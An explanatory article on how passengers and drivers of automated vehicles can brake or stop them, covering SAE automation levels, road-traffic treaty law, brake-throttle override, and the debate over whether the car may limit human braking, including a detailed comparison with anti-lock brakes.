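# Passenger braking and emergency stop controls in automated vehicles

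## Who can brake an automated car, and the kinds of stop

Passenger braking and emergency stop controls let a person inside an automated vehicle slow or stop it while it drives itself. The control may be an ordinary brake pedal, or a button or lever in a car without pedals. Designers and regulators must decide whether using the control makes the car brake at once and as hard as the person asks, brake less hard, or stop a little later in a place its software chooses.

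A passenger is in a car that is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h. A large dark object lies in the lane ahead, and the car has not slowed. If the sensors have missed the object, stopping now may prevent a crash. But if the object is an empty bag that the software has already classed as harmless, and a van is following a few metres behind, a hard stop is more likely than the bag to cause a crash. The passenger has a second or two to act, cannot see the van well and cannot know what the sensors detected. The passenger's options in that time depend on the car's hardware and on who is driving at that moment.

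### Pedals, and who is driving

The usual terms for automated driving come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, which the engineering association SAE International wrote jointly with ISO, the international standards body. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how the person and the machine divide the work of driving. The levels matter for braking mainly because they define the role of the person inside the car.

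In a car with pedals and driver assistance, a person drives. A Level 1 system, such as adaptive cruise control, handles either speed or steering. A Level 2 system handles both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes. Under the UN regulation on such assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, these systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver". In the motorway case, the person behind the wheel is therefore still the driver, even when not paying attention, and brakes as in any other car.

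A second kind of car has the same pedals but also an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is switched on. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat is the fallback user, who need not watch the road but must take over when the system alerts them to do so or when something has obviously failed. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A Level 4 system can stop the vehicle without help, but it works only in set conditions, such as certain roads or weather. Level 5 has no such limits. At Levels 4 and 5, the person is a passenger and has no part in driving, even when sitting behind the steering wheel.

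A person's role can therefore change during a trip even though they stay in the same seat with the same pedals. In one of SAE International's examples, someone drives to a motorway, becomes a passenger while a Level 4 motorway feature is on, and becomes the driver again at the exit. The role depends on the system's design, not the person's state. A fallback user who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback user, even though they can't do the job, whereas a Level 4 passenger is allowed to sleep.

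The third arrangement is a car with no pedals, built to drive itself on every trip. Everyone aboard is a passenger. J3016 also includes vehicles in this class if they have a brake pedal and steering wheel that are designed not to work in normal service, so a visible pedal may not work. Even a working pedal can be used from only one seat, so someone in the back of any of these cars has no brake.

The names of the roles vary slightly. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, SAE International uses "fallback-ready user" where the UN's texts use "fallback user", and British law has a "user-in-charge".

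### Asking the system to hand over

Under J3016, a system at Levels 1 to 3 disengages (switches off) as soon as the person asks, but a system at Level 4 or 5 may delay. In the standard's table of what the person and the system each do, the entry for the system at Levels 1 and 2 is "Disengages immediately upon driver request". Level 3 has the same entry with "user" in place of "driver". At Level 4 it becomes "May delay user-requested disengagement", and Level 5 has almost the same words. According to the table, a Level 4 or 5 system also disengages only after the vehicle has reached a stable stop or a driver has begun to drive.

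According to SAE International, a Level 3 system hands over control immediately because the fallback user has to be able to take over whenever necessary, and the need can arise from a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. The user is part of the safety design, and a Level 3 system that kept control would prevent them from acting as its backup.

A Level 4 system does not depend on a person being ready to drive, and someone who asks to take over may have been asleep a moment earlier. SAE International gives two examples of when it makes sense for the system to delay handing over control. A car halfway round a tight curve may hand over gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully re-engaged in driving. A car in a high-speed convoy, with gaps too small for a human driver, may leave the convoy first. Designers may also block takeovers entirely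 while the system is handling a failure, if that lowers the risk of a crash.

The table deals with who drives and has no entry for a person who presses the brake while the system keeps steering. A Level 4 car could therefore brake at once, delay the handover, and still fit the description. The table also treats a request to stop separately from a request to drive. It lists a user's request for a stable stop among the events that make a Level 4 system end the trip, along with a system failure and approaching conditions that the system cannot handle. The clause about delay does not mention the request to stop, but no deadline applies to that request either.

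J3016 is also a descriptive document. SAE International states that it "imposes no requirements" and warns against calling a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" because it does not match a level. Manufacturers assign the levels based on what they intend the feature to do. The words "may delay" and "immediately" in J3016 therefore create no legal permission or duty. Any legal limits on a person's braking come from binding rules set by governments and the UN. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

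### Four things a person can do

Pressing the brake pedal is the most familiar way to stop the car. Where the pedal works, this is an override, meaning a human input that replaces the system's command to the brakes, accelerator or steering. J3016 does not define the word, and manufacturers can build an override in different ways. Pressing the pedal may replace only the system's braking, so that the car slows while the software keeps it in its lane, and the system may resume when the person lifts their foot. In other designs, the same press may switch the whole system off. The difference matters much more on a bend than on a straight, empty road, because someone must steer once the system is off, and a startled person may have thought only about the pedal.

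Switching the system off is called deactivation, and it leaves the driving to a person. That suits someone who wants to drive, but the passenger in the motorway case wants to stop. After deactivation alone, that passenger would have to steer and brake a car moving at close to 110 km/h, with the object still ahead. In a car without pedals, nobody would be driving. This is presumably why, under J3016, the higher-level systems stay on until the car has stopped or someone else is driving it.

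A stop request is a passenger's command to stop, with the vehicle determining how and where. Unlike a brake pedal, the control doesn't let the passenger set how hard the vehicle brakes. For cars that people cannot drive, SAE International describes a hypothetical emergency stop lever. When a passenger pulls it, the system either drives to a safer place, such as a shoulder beside the lane, or stops in its path. A stop button in a driverless taxi can serve the same purpose.

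Calling for help brings in remote assistance, meaning fleet staff who advise the vehicle or talk to passengers from a distance without driving it. SAE International uses the term more narrowly, for advice to a vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. In one of its examples, a car has stopped for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE International treats talking to customers as part of running the fleet, and working the brakes from a distance in real time as remote driving. A call may lead to a stop, but it does not itself brake the car, which travels about 30 metres per second at 110 km/h.

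### Where the car ends up

The results also differ in two ways. One is how sharply the car slows. From 110 km/h, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second, which is near the limit of good tyres on a dry road, stops in about 58 metres and just under 4 seconds. At a gentle 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 233 metres and 15 seconds. The gentle stop gives the van behind far more time to react, but if the object ahead is solid and 100 metres away, the car will hit it.

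Stops also differ in where the car ends up. A stop in lane is a controlled stop in the vehicle's present path, possibly in live traffic. A pull-over is a stop made after moving out of the traffic lane, so it also requires working steering, sensors that can find a gap, and somewhere to go. Either kind of stop can be gentle or abrupt. Someone who stamps on a working brake pedal and holds it down will usually brake hard and stop in lane, whether or not they meant to stop there.

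An automated driving system can stop the vehicle by itself through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines as the system's response to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines that condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A person can also bring the vehicle to this condition. After a tyre bursts at Level 3, for example, the fallback user may take the wheel, switch on the hazard lights and steer onto the shoulder.

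ISO's standard sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, both of which leave the car in a traffic lane. A planned second part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* covers pulling over to stop on the road shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance to the UN rules, under which the vehicle might come to a full stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, in each case with the parking brake on. Under China's mandatory standard of July 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the system should aim to stop at the roadside, or in its current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

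A minimal risk condition can leave a car in traffic, though J3016 is not quite consistent on this. Its definition allows the condition to be a stop in the current lane, but its passage on the emergency lever presents a minimal risk condition and a stop in path as alternatives. It also has a third category, the failure mitigation strategy, for a controlled stop in path that the vehicle makes when the automated driving system itself has failed, or when a fallback user has ignored its requests for too long. A car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing could therefore be described as a minimal risk condition or a failure mitigation strategy, depending on why it stopped.

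The ISO standard covers the manoeuvre from start to end but not the decision to start it, because "there is no general agreement" in the industry on how to classify the many possible causes. The standard therefore leaves open whether a frightened passenger's command should be one of those causes, and whether it should take priority over the system's own assessment of the road.

There are three competing views on how much control people in an automated car should have over its braking. One is that a person's braking must always take effect, whatever the automated driving system has computed. Another is that the vehicle may limit or refuse a braking command that would make a crash more likely, much as anti-lock brakes release a wheel that is about to lock while the driver is still pressing the pedal. The third is that passengers should request a stop and let the vehicle choose how and where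 to stop.

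## The view that a person's braking should always take effect

On this view, the car in the motorway case would brake as hard as the passenger pressed the pedal, even if the object turned out to be an empty bag. The idea predates automated driving and has a long history in traffic law.

### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The *Convention on Road Traffic*, a treaty concluded in Vienna in 1968 and in force since 1977, sets common traffic rules for the countries that join it. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Under Article 13, drivers must keep to a speed that lets them stop within the distance they can see ahead. An annex on equipment requires brakes that the driver can easily operate from the driving position, plus a secondary brake that can stop the car if the main one fails.

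Driver assistance made these articles harder to reconcile with the technical rules for vehicles. One body at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) looks after the Convention and another writes the technical rules, and by 2009 the two sets of rules no longer matched. One proposal was to treat any vehicle approved under the technical rules as automatically complying with the Convention. France and Germany objected in a joint position paper, *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic, 1968, and the Vehicle Technical Regulations* (UNECE, 2010). They argued that such a clause would make an approved system lawful even if it overrode the driver, which they called "unacceptable".

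France and Germany did not oppose all intervention, however. They accepted cruise control, because the driver can override it at any time, and speed limiters, which they compared to the limits of the engine. Systems such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and acts faster than a driver can, were harder to judge. The two governments would accept these if the intervention matched what the driver wanted and came only at the last moment, when the driver could no longer handle the situation. They warned that a system that intervened too early could make it harder for the driver to control the car.

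Agreement on an amendment took several more years. Pesut, a UNECE official, reported no consensus on whether or how to change Article 8 in a 2014 presentation, *Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving*. Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy had proposed a text that January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014). The amendment took effect on 23 March 2016. It allowed systems that take over driving tasks if they conform to the UN vehicle regulations "or can be overridden or switched off by the driver" (International Diplomat, *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*).

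Because of the "or" in that sentence, a system that met the UN's technical rules qualified under the treaty with or without an override, and only systems outside those rules had to have one. The driver's power to override therefore depended largely on the technical rules, which governments revise far more readily than the treaty. UN News reported that in June 2026 governments amended about 90 of the rules at once, partly to cover vehicles without traditional driver controls.

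The 2016 amendment also left it unclear how much automation the treaty allowed. In the European Commission's *WG2 conclusions/recommendations on road safety*, a working group asked EU member states to confirm whether the treaty covered Levels 3 and 4 if a driver was able to take over. On that reading, a car could do all the driving only if a driver who could take over was aboard.

Article 34 bis of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic treats the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, provided that the system complies with national technical rules, any international ones that apply, and national law on how such vehicles operate. It does not require an override. The article applies only within the country whose national rules the system meets, so no country has to admit automated vehicles because its neighbour does. Eight governments, including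 France, proposed the article in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), and the United Nations recorded its acceptance in January 2022.

Supporters of this view can point out that Article 34 bis deals with the absence of a driver and contains nothing that lets a system overrule a driver who is present. This seems a fair reading, but it limits the legal argument to people who are driving or about to drive, and the Convention never gave passengers a right to brake.

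### Why engineers trust the brake pedal

In a conventional car, pressing the service brake (the ordinary foot brake) pushes hydraulic fluid towards the wheels, and a booster multiplies the driver's force. The pedal still works if the engine's software or the booster fails, though without the booster the driver has to push much harder. The brake is a good backup because it does not depend on the parts most likely to have caused the trouble.

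A series of runaway cars in the United States tested this idea. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), a proposed rule from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the fullest official account. On 28 August 2009, a Lexus on loan from a dealer failed to stop at the end of a highway near San Diego, and four people died. The driver had served 19 years in the California Highway Patrol. Investigators found evidence that stacked, unsecured floor mats had trapped the accelerator pedal. Heat damage to the brakes showed that the driver had braked for a long time without being able to control the car.

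NHTSA used owners' complaints to work out how a car with sound brakes can run away. A driver speeds up to overtake, then releases the accelerator, but the pedal stays down. The driver brakes as usual while the engine keeps driving the car forward. Prolonged light braking heats the brakes until they lose power. In most light vehicles, the brake booster also relies on engine vacuum, which an open throttle weakens, and a driver who pumps the brake pedal can quickly use up what is left. One owner, whose car had reached 80 mph (about 130 km/h), could slow it only to 60 mph by riding the brakes, and finally shifted into neutral. Pressing the brake pedal hard and steadily would usually have overpowered the engine, but frightened drivers often didn't do so.

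Manufacturers responded with brake-throttle override, which gives the brake pedal priority over the accelerator. Software continuously checks the positions of both pedals. When they conflict, it ignores or reduces the accelerator command by partly or fully closing the throttle, cutting fuel or, in an electric car, reducing the current to the motor. This may take about a second, after which the driver can stop the car with ordinary effort. On engines that supply the brake booster with vacuum, closing the throttle also helps preserve power assistance.

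NASA, which studied Toyota's electronic throttles for NHTSA, called letting the brake override the throttle "a broad defense against unintended engine power", whether the cause was electronic, mechanical or in the software. The core of the engineering case is that the designer does not have to predict the fault and the driver does not have to diagnose it. The runaway cars show that a driver needs the brake to override the throttle even when the cause is as simple as a floor mat. They do not prove that software had failed, since NASA found no electronic cause of large unintended throttle openings in ten months of work.

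NHTSA never required brake-throttle override. It withdrew its proposed requirement in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) because manufacturers had fitted the feature to every new light vehicle on the US market as of model year 2018.

This precedent has limits, though. Brake-throttle override is software, and some versions try to infer the driver's intent. If the car is barely moving and the driver presses the brake first and then the accelerator, the system may leave both commands in force, because drivers do this on purpose when positioning a trailer. NHTSA saw no particular safety problem with this. The override also doesn't help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake and never touches the brake.

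Not every automated car has a hydraulic pedal to fall back on. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed new brake rules for cars without manual controls. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the brake control in such a car would be a part that turns an electronic command from the driving system into physical force. A stop button in that car would be as independent as a pedal only if designers gave it its own connection to the brakes that bypasses the driving software.

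### Whoever answers for the outcome

The argument from responsibility is that it is unfair, and probably unsafe, to hold someone responsible for a crash while denying them the means to prevent it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, makes the driver alone responsible for controlling the vehicle and allows the system to help only "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time".

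Several of the regulation's technical requirements follow from that. The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off safely at any moment. An override can be temporary and can be made through the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission. The system's actions must also leave the driver enough time to react, including when it fails or switches off. A driver with the legal right to intervene but only half a second to do so would be responsible for the vehicle without being able to control it.

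This argument is hard to fault at Level 2. It also applies to much of Level 3, where the fallback user is the system's backup, although UN Regulation 157, on Level 3 lane-keeping systems, attaches conditions to overrides. At Level 4, it starts to support the opposite view. If the company that built or runs the car is responsible for its driving, the same principle suggests the company should have the final say over the brakes.

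Supporters can answer that the passenger may still be hurt in a crash, and that people who may be hurt have a claim to some control over the danger, even if no court would blame them for the crash. This is a different argument, however, and it applies to more people than the passenger. The driver of a van behind may also be hurt, and has no say in whether the car ahead brakes.

### Faults that the system cannot detect

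Suppose that the object on the motorway is a steel beam that the software has classed as a bag, and the passenger brakes. A system that can override the passenger would weigh the danger ahead, which it estimates at almost nothing, against the real danger from the van behind, and would not brake hard. That decision would follow from the original mistake, so it would not be an independent check on it. A car that can override its passenger is therefore most likely to do so wrongly in the cases where the passenger's braking could have helped.

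Regulators accept that systems have blind spots of this kind. Driver assistance "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions", according to the introduction to UNECE's Regulation 171. Manufacturers must list any declared limits that the system cannot detect and justify to the approval authority why this does not make it unsafe. An automated driving system must meet a higher standard and manage every situation its designers could reasonably expect on the roads it is built for. That standard does not cover situations nobody expected, and driverless taxis have misjudged some of those in service. A passenger may also feel a shudder or smell smoke that the vehicle has no sensor to detect.

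Unknown faults are a strong reason to trust the person on whether to stop, but a weaker reason to trust them on how hard to brake. Different sensors may cover the front and the rear, so a system can be wrong about the beam ahead and still be right about the van behind. The passenger may have a clear view ahead and almost none behind.

### The right to stop braking

Ordinary vehicles already have systems that brake automatically, and the rules for these systems let the driver override them. UNECE's *Regulation No 131 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2014) covers automatic emergency braking on buses and lorries. The system detects a likely collision with a vehicle ahead, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. Emergency braking means a demand for a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², and it may begin no earlier than three seconds before the predicted impact.

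The driver can cancel this braking at any time through "a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator fully. Switching on the indicator can also count. The action must show that the driver is aware of the emergency, and each manufacturer must give the approval authority a list of the actions its system accepts. A lorry driver who has seen the stopped car and is already steering around it can therefore continue without the brakes coming on.

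The rule exists partly because automatic braking can be wrong. In one of the approval tests, the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two cars parked 4.5 metres apart, and the system fails if it warns or brakes. In the introduction to its regulation, UNECE also raises the concern that false alarms on real roads could lead drivers to switch the system off.

Emergency braking rules protect the driver's right to stop braking as well as the right to brake. They give a full press of the accelerator priority over the brake, whereas brake-throttle override gives the brake priority over the accelerator. The two rules are consistent only if both rest on the principle that the driver's deliberate action should prevail, whichever pedal the driver uses.

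This makes the principle awkward to extend to passengers. Applied in full, it would let someone who had been reading for an hour cancel an emergency stop by pressing the accelerator, which hardly anyone would want. Supporters of a passenger's brake need a narrower rule, under which a passenger can always add braking but never reduce it. Since the driver's authority can't justify this rule, they also have to argue that stopping unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to stop when necessary.

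### People who are not driving

The legal and engineering traditions both assume an attentive, competent adult in the driver's seat. The *Convention on Road Traffic* makes this explicit in Article 8, which also requires drivers to be physically and mentally fit and to have the necessary knowledge and skill. An automated car may carry a child, who meets none of these conditions, or a sleeping adult whose foot slides onto the pedal. A rule that braking must always take effect would give full control of the brakes to a child in the front seat but no control to an alert adult in the back.

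US regulators proposed in June 2026 to stop requiring a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. Cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing requirements, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Crowell & Moring add that a pedal could be a safety risk because passengers could press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system.

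Even skilled drivers can fail to stop a car. The San Diego driver, a trained patrol officer, used the brakes and still could not stop. This case supports the view that a person's braking should always take effect, because brake-throttle override would probably have let ordinary braking work. But NHTSA's account of drivers who pumped or stabbed at the pedal also shows how people brake when they are frightened.

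The best reply is that a needless stop usually does less harm than a car nobody can stop. A child's prank on a quiet street delays the car by a few seconds and perhaps spills some coffee, whereas a car that drives on towards a beam may kill everyone aboard. Article 13 of the Convention gives this view some support, since it requires a following driver to leave enough room to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. The van a few metres behind at 110 km/h is breaking that rule, and it seems odd to take away the passenger's brake because someone else is tailgating. However, Article 17 forbids drivers to brake abruptly unless safety requires it.

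A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Let *p* be the chance that a stop was needed, given that the person has braked. Let *H* be the extra harm when the car refuses a stop that was needed, and *h* the extra harm when it obeys one that was not. Obeying every press does less harm on average than refusing every press when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, or in other words when

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *H*).

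If a wrongful refusal is nine times as harmful as a needless stop, always obeying is better than always refusing as long as more than one press in ten is justified. If the two harms are equal, more than half of presses must be justified for obeying to be better. A car could in theory do better than either policy by telling justified presses from unjustified ones, but the argument from unknown faults is a reason to doubt that it could do so when it matters most.

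On an empty street at 30 km/h, the harm from an unnecessary stop, *h*, is close to zero, so the view is easy to defend even if a nervous passenger is nearly always wrong about the need to brake. On the motorway, with the van close behind, *h* could be several deaths, and the passenger would need to be right far more often for the view to be defensible.

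## The view that the car may limit a braking command, and the comparison with anti-lock brakes

A car that obeys every press of the brake pedal will sometimes cause a crash, for example on a motorway with a van close behind. Under a competing view, the car may therefore brake less hard than the person asks, or later, or not at all, when obeying would make a crash more likely. Supporters can cite the anti-lock braking system (ABS), which most drivers already have and which eases the brakes while the driver's foot is hard on the pedal. Whether ABS supports letting an automated car overrule its passenger depends on what ABS overrides and what information it uses to do so.

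### Why a locked wheel is dangerous

A brake slows the wheel, and friction between the tyre and the road then slows the car. For the road to push back on the tyre, the wheel has to turn a little more slowly than the car's speed would imply. Engineers express the difference as wheel slip:

*s* = (*v* − *rω*) / *v*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *r* is the wheel's radius and *ω* is its angular speed. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked wheel. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the tread is moving round the axle at 85 km/h, the slip is 0.15.

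Friction rises steeply as slip grows from zero. On most paved roads it peaks at a slip of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, then falls towards the lower value of a sliding tyre. The tyre brakes hardest at the peak, which is very difficult for a driver to hold with the pedal. Below the peak, extra slip increases friction, which helps to keep the wheel turning. Beyond it, extra slip reduces friction, so the wheel slows even faster and usually locks within a fraction of a second unless the brake eases.

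A locked wheel loses some stopping power, but the loss of steering is often worse. When a front wheel rolls at a slight angle to the car's path, the tread grips the road, the tyre distorts and the road pushes the car sideways. A locked tyre slides in whatever direction the car is already going. Sliding friction acts directly against that motion, however far the driver turns the steering wheel, so the car carries straight on. If the rear wheels lock instead, nothing holds the back of the car in line and it can spin.

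Racing drivers learn to keep a tyre near its peak grip by feel. According to Kahane and Dang's 2009 study for NHTSA, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, few other people can do so in an emergency. The average driver either brakes too timidly or presses so hard that the wheels lock.

### How ABS works

A sensor at each wheel measures how fast it is turning, and a controller watches for a wheel that is slowing implausibly quickly. Even on a dry road with good tyres, a car can lose only about 9 or 10 metres per second of speed every second. A wheel that is slowing several times faster than that must be about to lock. The controller then works the valves between the pedal and that wheel's brake:

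1. It holds the pressure, by closing the valve that lets fluid in. The driver can press harder, but the brake at that wheel no longer responds.
2. If the wheel keeps slowing too fast, it releases pressure through another valve, and the road spins the wheel back up.
3. Once the wheel has recovered, it reapplies the pressure until the wheel again starts to slow too quickly.

The cycle repeats many times a second. The driver hears a noise and feels the pedal shudder, and only has to keep pressing.

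ABS does involve some inference. Calculating slip requires the car's true speed, which a basic system doesn't measure, so the controller estimates it from the speeds of all four wheels and from how fast a car can plausibly slow down. But it can correct a bad estimate almost at once, because new wheel speeds arrive every few milliseconds.

Anti-lock brakes shorten the stopping distance on a good road. A car that brakes with constant friction *μ* stops in a distance of *v*² / (2*μg*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose that friction is 0.9 at its peak and 0.75 with the wheels locked, which are illustrative values for dry tarmac. From 100 km/h, a car stops in about 44 m at peak friction and about 52 m with locked wheels. After 44 m, the car with locked wheels is still doing about 41 km/h. Real systems do slightly worse than the ideal because they cycle around the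 peak and can't stay exactly on it.

### Test tracks and real crashes

Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS at a track in Ohio, each with the system on and off. Kahane and Dang report that ABS shortened the typical panic stop by only 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. On gravel, it made the stop 28% longer. Locked wheels push up a heap of gravel in front of them that helps slow the car, but ABS keeps the wheels rolling, so the heap doesn't form. Loose snow has a similar effect.

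ABS improved control much more than stopping distance. In 494 straight-line stops with ABS on, no vehicle turned out of line. With ABS off, vehicles turned out of line in 72 of 88 stops on a wet and very slippery road sealant, 11 times by more than 45 degrees. The cars with ABS also got round a curve or changed lanes during a panic stop every time.

Results on public roads were less impressive. Kahane and Dang used US crash data from 1995 to 2007 to compare cars with ABS to cars of the same makes and models without it. They adjusted for differences in the number and use of cars in each group by measuring other crashes against a baseline of crashes in which ABS could hardly matter, such as being hit while parked.

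| Change in crashes for cars with ABS | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet, snowy or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet, snowy or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Sliding sideways into a fixed object (also counted in the row above) | +30% | +85% | +20% | +43% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |
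| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

Anti-lock brakes had about zero net effect on fatal crashes. For cars, the 90% confidence range runs from a 2% increase to a 4% reduction. Light trucks and vans had a 1% increase, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall, by 6% in cars (a range of 4% to 8%) and 8% in light trucks and vans (3% to 11%). Most of that reduction came from fewer drivers running into other vehicles, especially on wet roads.

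The rise in cars running off the road is harder to explain. It was much larger at first, reaching 28% for fatal crashes in the early 1990s. Researchers suspected that drivers lifted their foot off the pedal when it shuddered, or pumped it as they had learned to do with older brakes. Drivers might also have taken more risks because they trusted ABS. Another possibility is that ABS let panicking drivers swerve off the road when they would once have slid straight ahead.

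NHTSA tested these ideas with simulators, interviews and observation of ordinary drivers, and found little evidence for any except unfamiliarity. From 1995, NHTSA and the industry taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer", and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes fell to 9% (3% to 15%) over the following years. Kahane and Dang think better understanding may account for the drop, but they have no convincing explanation for the remaining increase. One possibility is that hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so that even moderate steering starts a spin, which ABS alone usually can't stop.

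The ABS record is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Drivers accepted the system, and it prevented many minor crashes, but it did not measurably reduce deaths. NHTSA considered requiring ABS but shelved the idea in 1996. The record also shows that a system can brake well on a test track and still help less on the road if people don't understand what it is doing when they press the pedal.

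### Stability control and brake assist

Electronic stability control goes further than ABS, because it can brake when the driver has not touched the pedal. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is rotating and sliding. If the two differ, it brakes one or more wheels separately, or cuts engine power, to bring the car back to the path the driver is steering. For example, if the back of the car swings out on a left-hand bend, braking the outer front wheel pulls the nose back towards the right and can stop the spin.

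Stability control has a much better safety record than ABS. Kahane and Dang cite a 2007 NHTSA evaluation in which it cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks and vans, compared with similar vehicles that had only ABS. For cars, the 9% increase from ABS and this 36% reduction combine to 1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70, or 30% fewer such crashes than with neither system. The United States required stability control on all new light vehicles from September 2011. Stability control uses the same sensors and valves as ABS, so in practice the rule put ABS in every new car too.

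Brake assist, by contrast, brakes harder than the driver asked. According to Toyota (1997), frightened drivers often don't press the pedal hard enough. Its system measures how fast and how forcefully the foot moves, estimates whether the driver wants an emergency stop and, if so, adds brake pressure. Toyota said this shortened emergency stopping distance by about 30%. For example, a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 64 m to stop. A 30% reduction would bring that to 45 m, close to the limit of the tyres in the earlier example.

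Toyota rejected the simpler option of amplifying every light press because it would make the car hard to control in normal driving, and people would get used to pressing lightly. NHTSA studied how people brake with several such systems and likewise describes them as responding to a rapid and sizeable press.

Brake assist is in one respect a closer precedent for automated cars than ABS, because it infers what the driver wants from an ambiguous movement of the foot. But it can only increase the braking the driver has already asked for, not reduce it on the assumption that the driver would prefer to keep going. If the inference is wrong, the car brakes harder than necessary.

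### From anti-lock brakes to automated cars

The argument for extending the ABS precedent to automated cars is roughly that a car with far more information than its passenger should be allowed to limit the passenger's braking. A driver who stamps on the pedal commands full pressure at every wheel but wants a short stop under control. ABS overrides the command to deliver that stop, and hardly anyone objects. It does this with four wheel sensors, whereas an automated car has sensors facing in every direction and can measure the gap to a van that its passenger cannot see.

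Published comparisons with anti-lock brakes (ABS) appear mainly in research on how people work with automation, where they tend to support a narrower conclusion. Young, Stanton and Harris, in *Driving automation*, distinguish hard automation, which can override the person, from soft automation, which the person can override. They class ABS and stability control as hard. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward*, also class ABS as hard because it is always active and drivers can't switch it off.

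Both papers borrow the distinction from aircraft. Airbus flight software stops pilots from stalling the aircraft or exceeding set limits on how sharply it manoeuvres. On Boeing's 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches such a limit, but a pilot who keeps pushing can exceed it. Young and colleagues give an example where the Airbus approach helps. A pilot panics after a collision warning and pulls the nose up so sharply that the aircraft would soon stall. The software applies full thrust, and the aircraft climbs without stalling. As with ABS, the system achieves as much of what the person intended as physics allows.

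The same software can also block a command the pilot needs. At Bilbao in 2001, an Airbus crew tried to abandon a landing in turbulence and the automatic protection prevented it. Nobody died, but the aircraft was beyond repair. In 1985, a Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet after an engine failure, and its crew saved it with control movements that a hard limit would have blocked. Young and colleagues add that a hard limit might also have prevented the dive. They counted nine major accidents related to automation in modern airliners over about two decades, six of them in Airbus aircraft. They call this a coarse comparison because it doesn't account for how many aircraft each company had in service or how often they flew.

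Young and colleagues conclude that hard automation suits only functions where the context does not matter, such as ABS. A wheel that is about to lock needs less brake pressure whether the driver is avoiding a child or showing off. Their counterexample is a speed limiter that the driver cannot override. If an oncoming car appears while the driver is overtaking, the safest response may be to accelerate past the limit for a few seconds, but the limiter has no information about the other car and holds the speed down. An override switch doesn't help, because the driver has no time to find it.

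Whether to stop for an object on the motorway depends on context, so the researchers who put ABS in the same category as other machines that override people give little support to a car that refuses to stop. Banks and colleagues also class automatic emergency braking as hard. This is doubtful, because the UN rules for buses and lorries let the driver cancel it, and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute notes in *Driving dynamics and technical aspects of automated vehicles* that such systems are generally not allowed to overrule a human.

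### Where the comparison breaks down

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) still stop the car, as the driver wants. On gravel, the driver probably wants the shortest stop and gets a longer one in exchange for steering, but the car still stops. When an automated car does not brake on a passenger's command, it keeps moving even though the passenger wanted it to stop. A supporter could reply that the passenger really wanted to avoid being hurt, and that stopping was only a means to that end. That may well be true, but if the passenger's goal is defined this broadly, any refusal to brake would count as obedience, and the ABS precedent would no longer limit what the car may do.

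ABS also works on a much shorter timescale. It releases a brake for a fraction of a second and immediately detects whether the wheel has recovered. There is no comparable check when a car overrides a passenger's command to stop. If the software has classed a steel beam as a bag, the first clear evidence of the mistake may be the impact. If the passenger smells smoke that no sensor detects, the car could wrongly keep driving for minutes.

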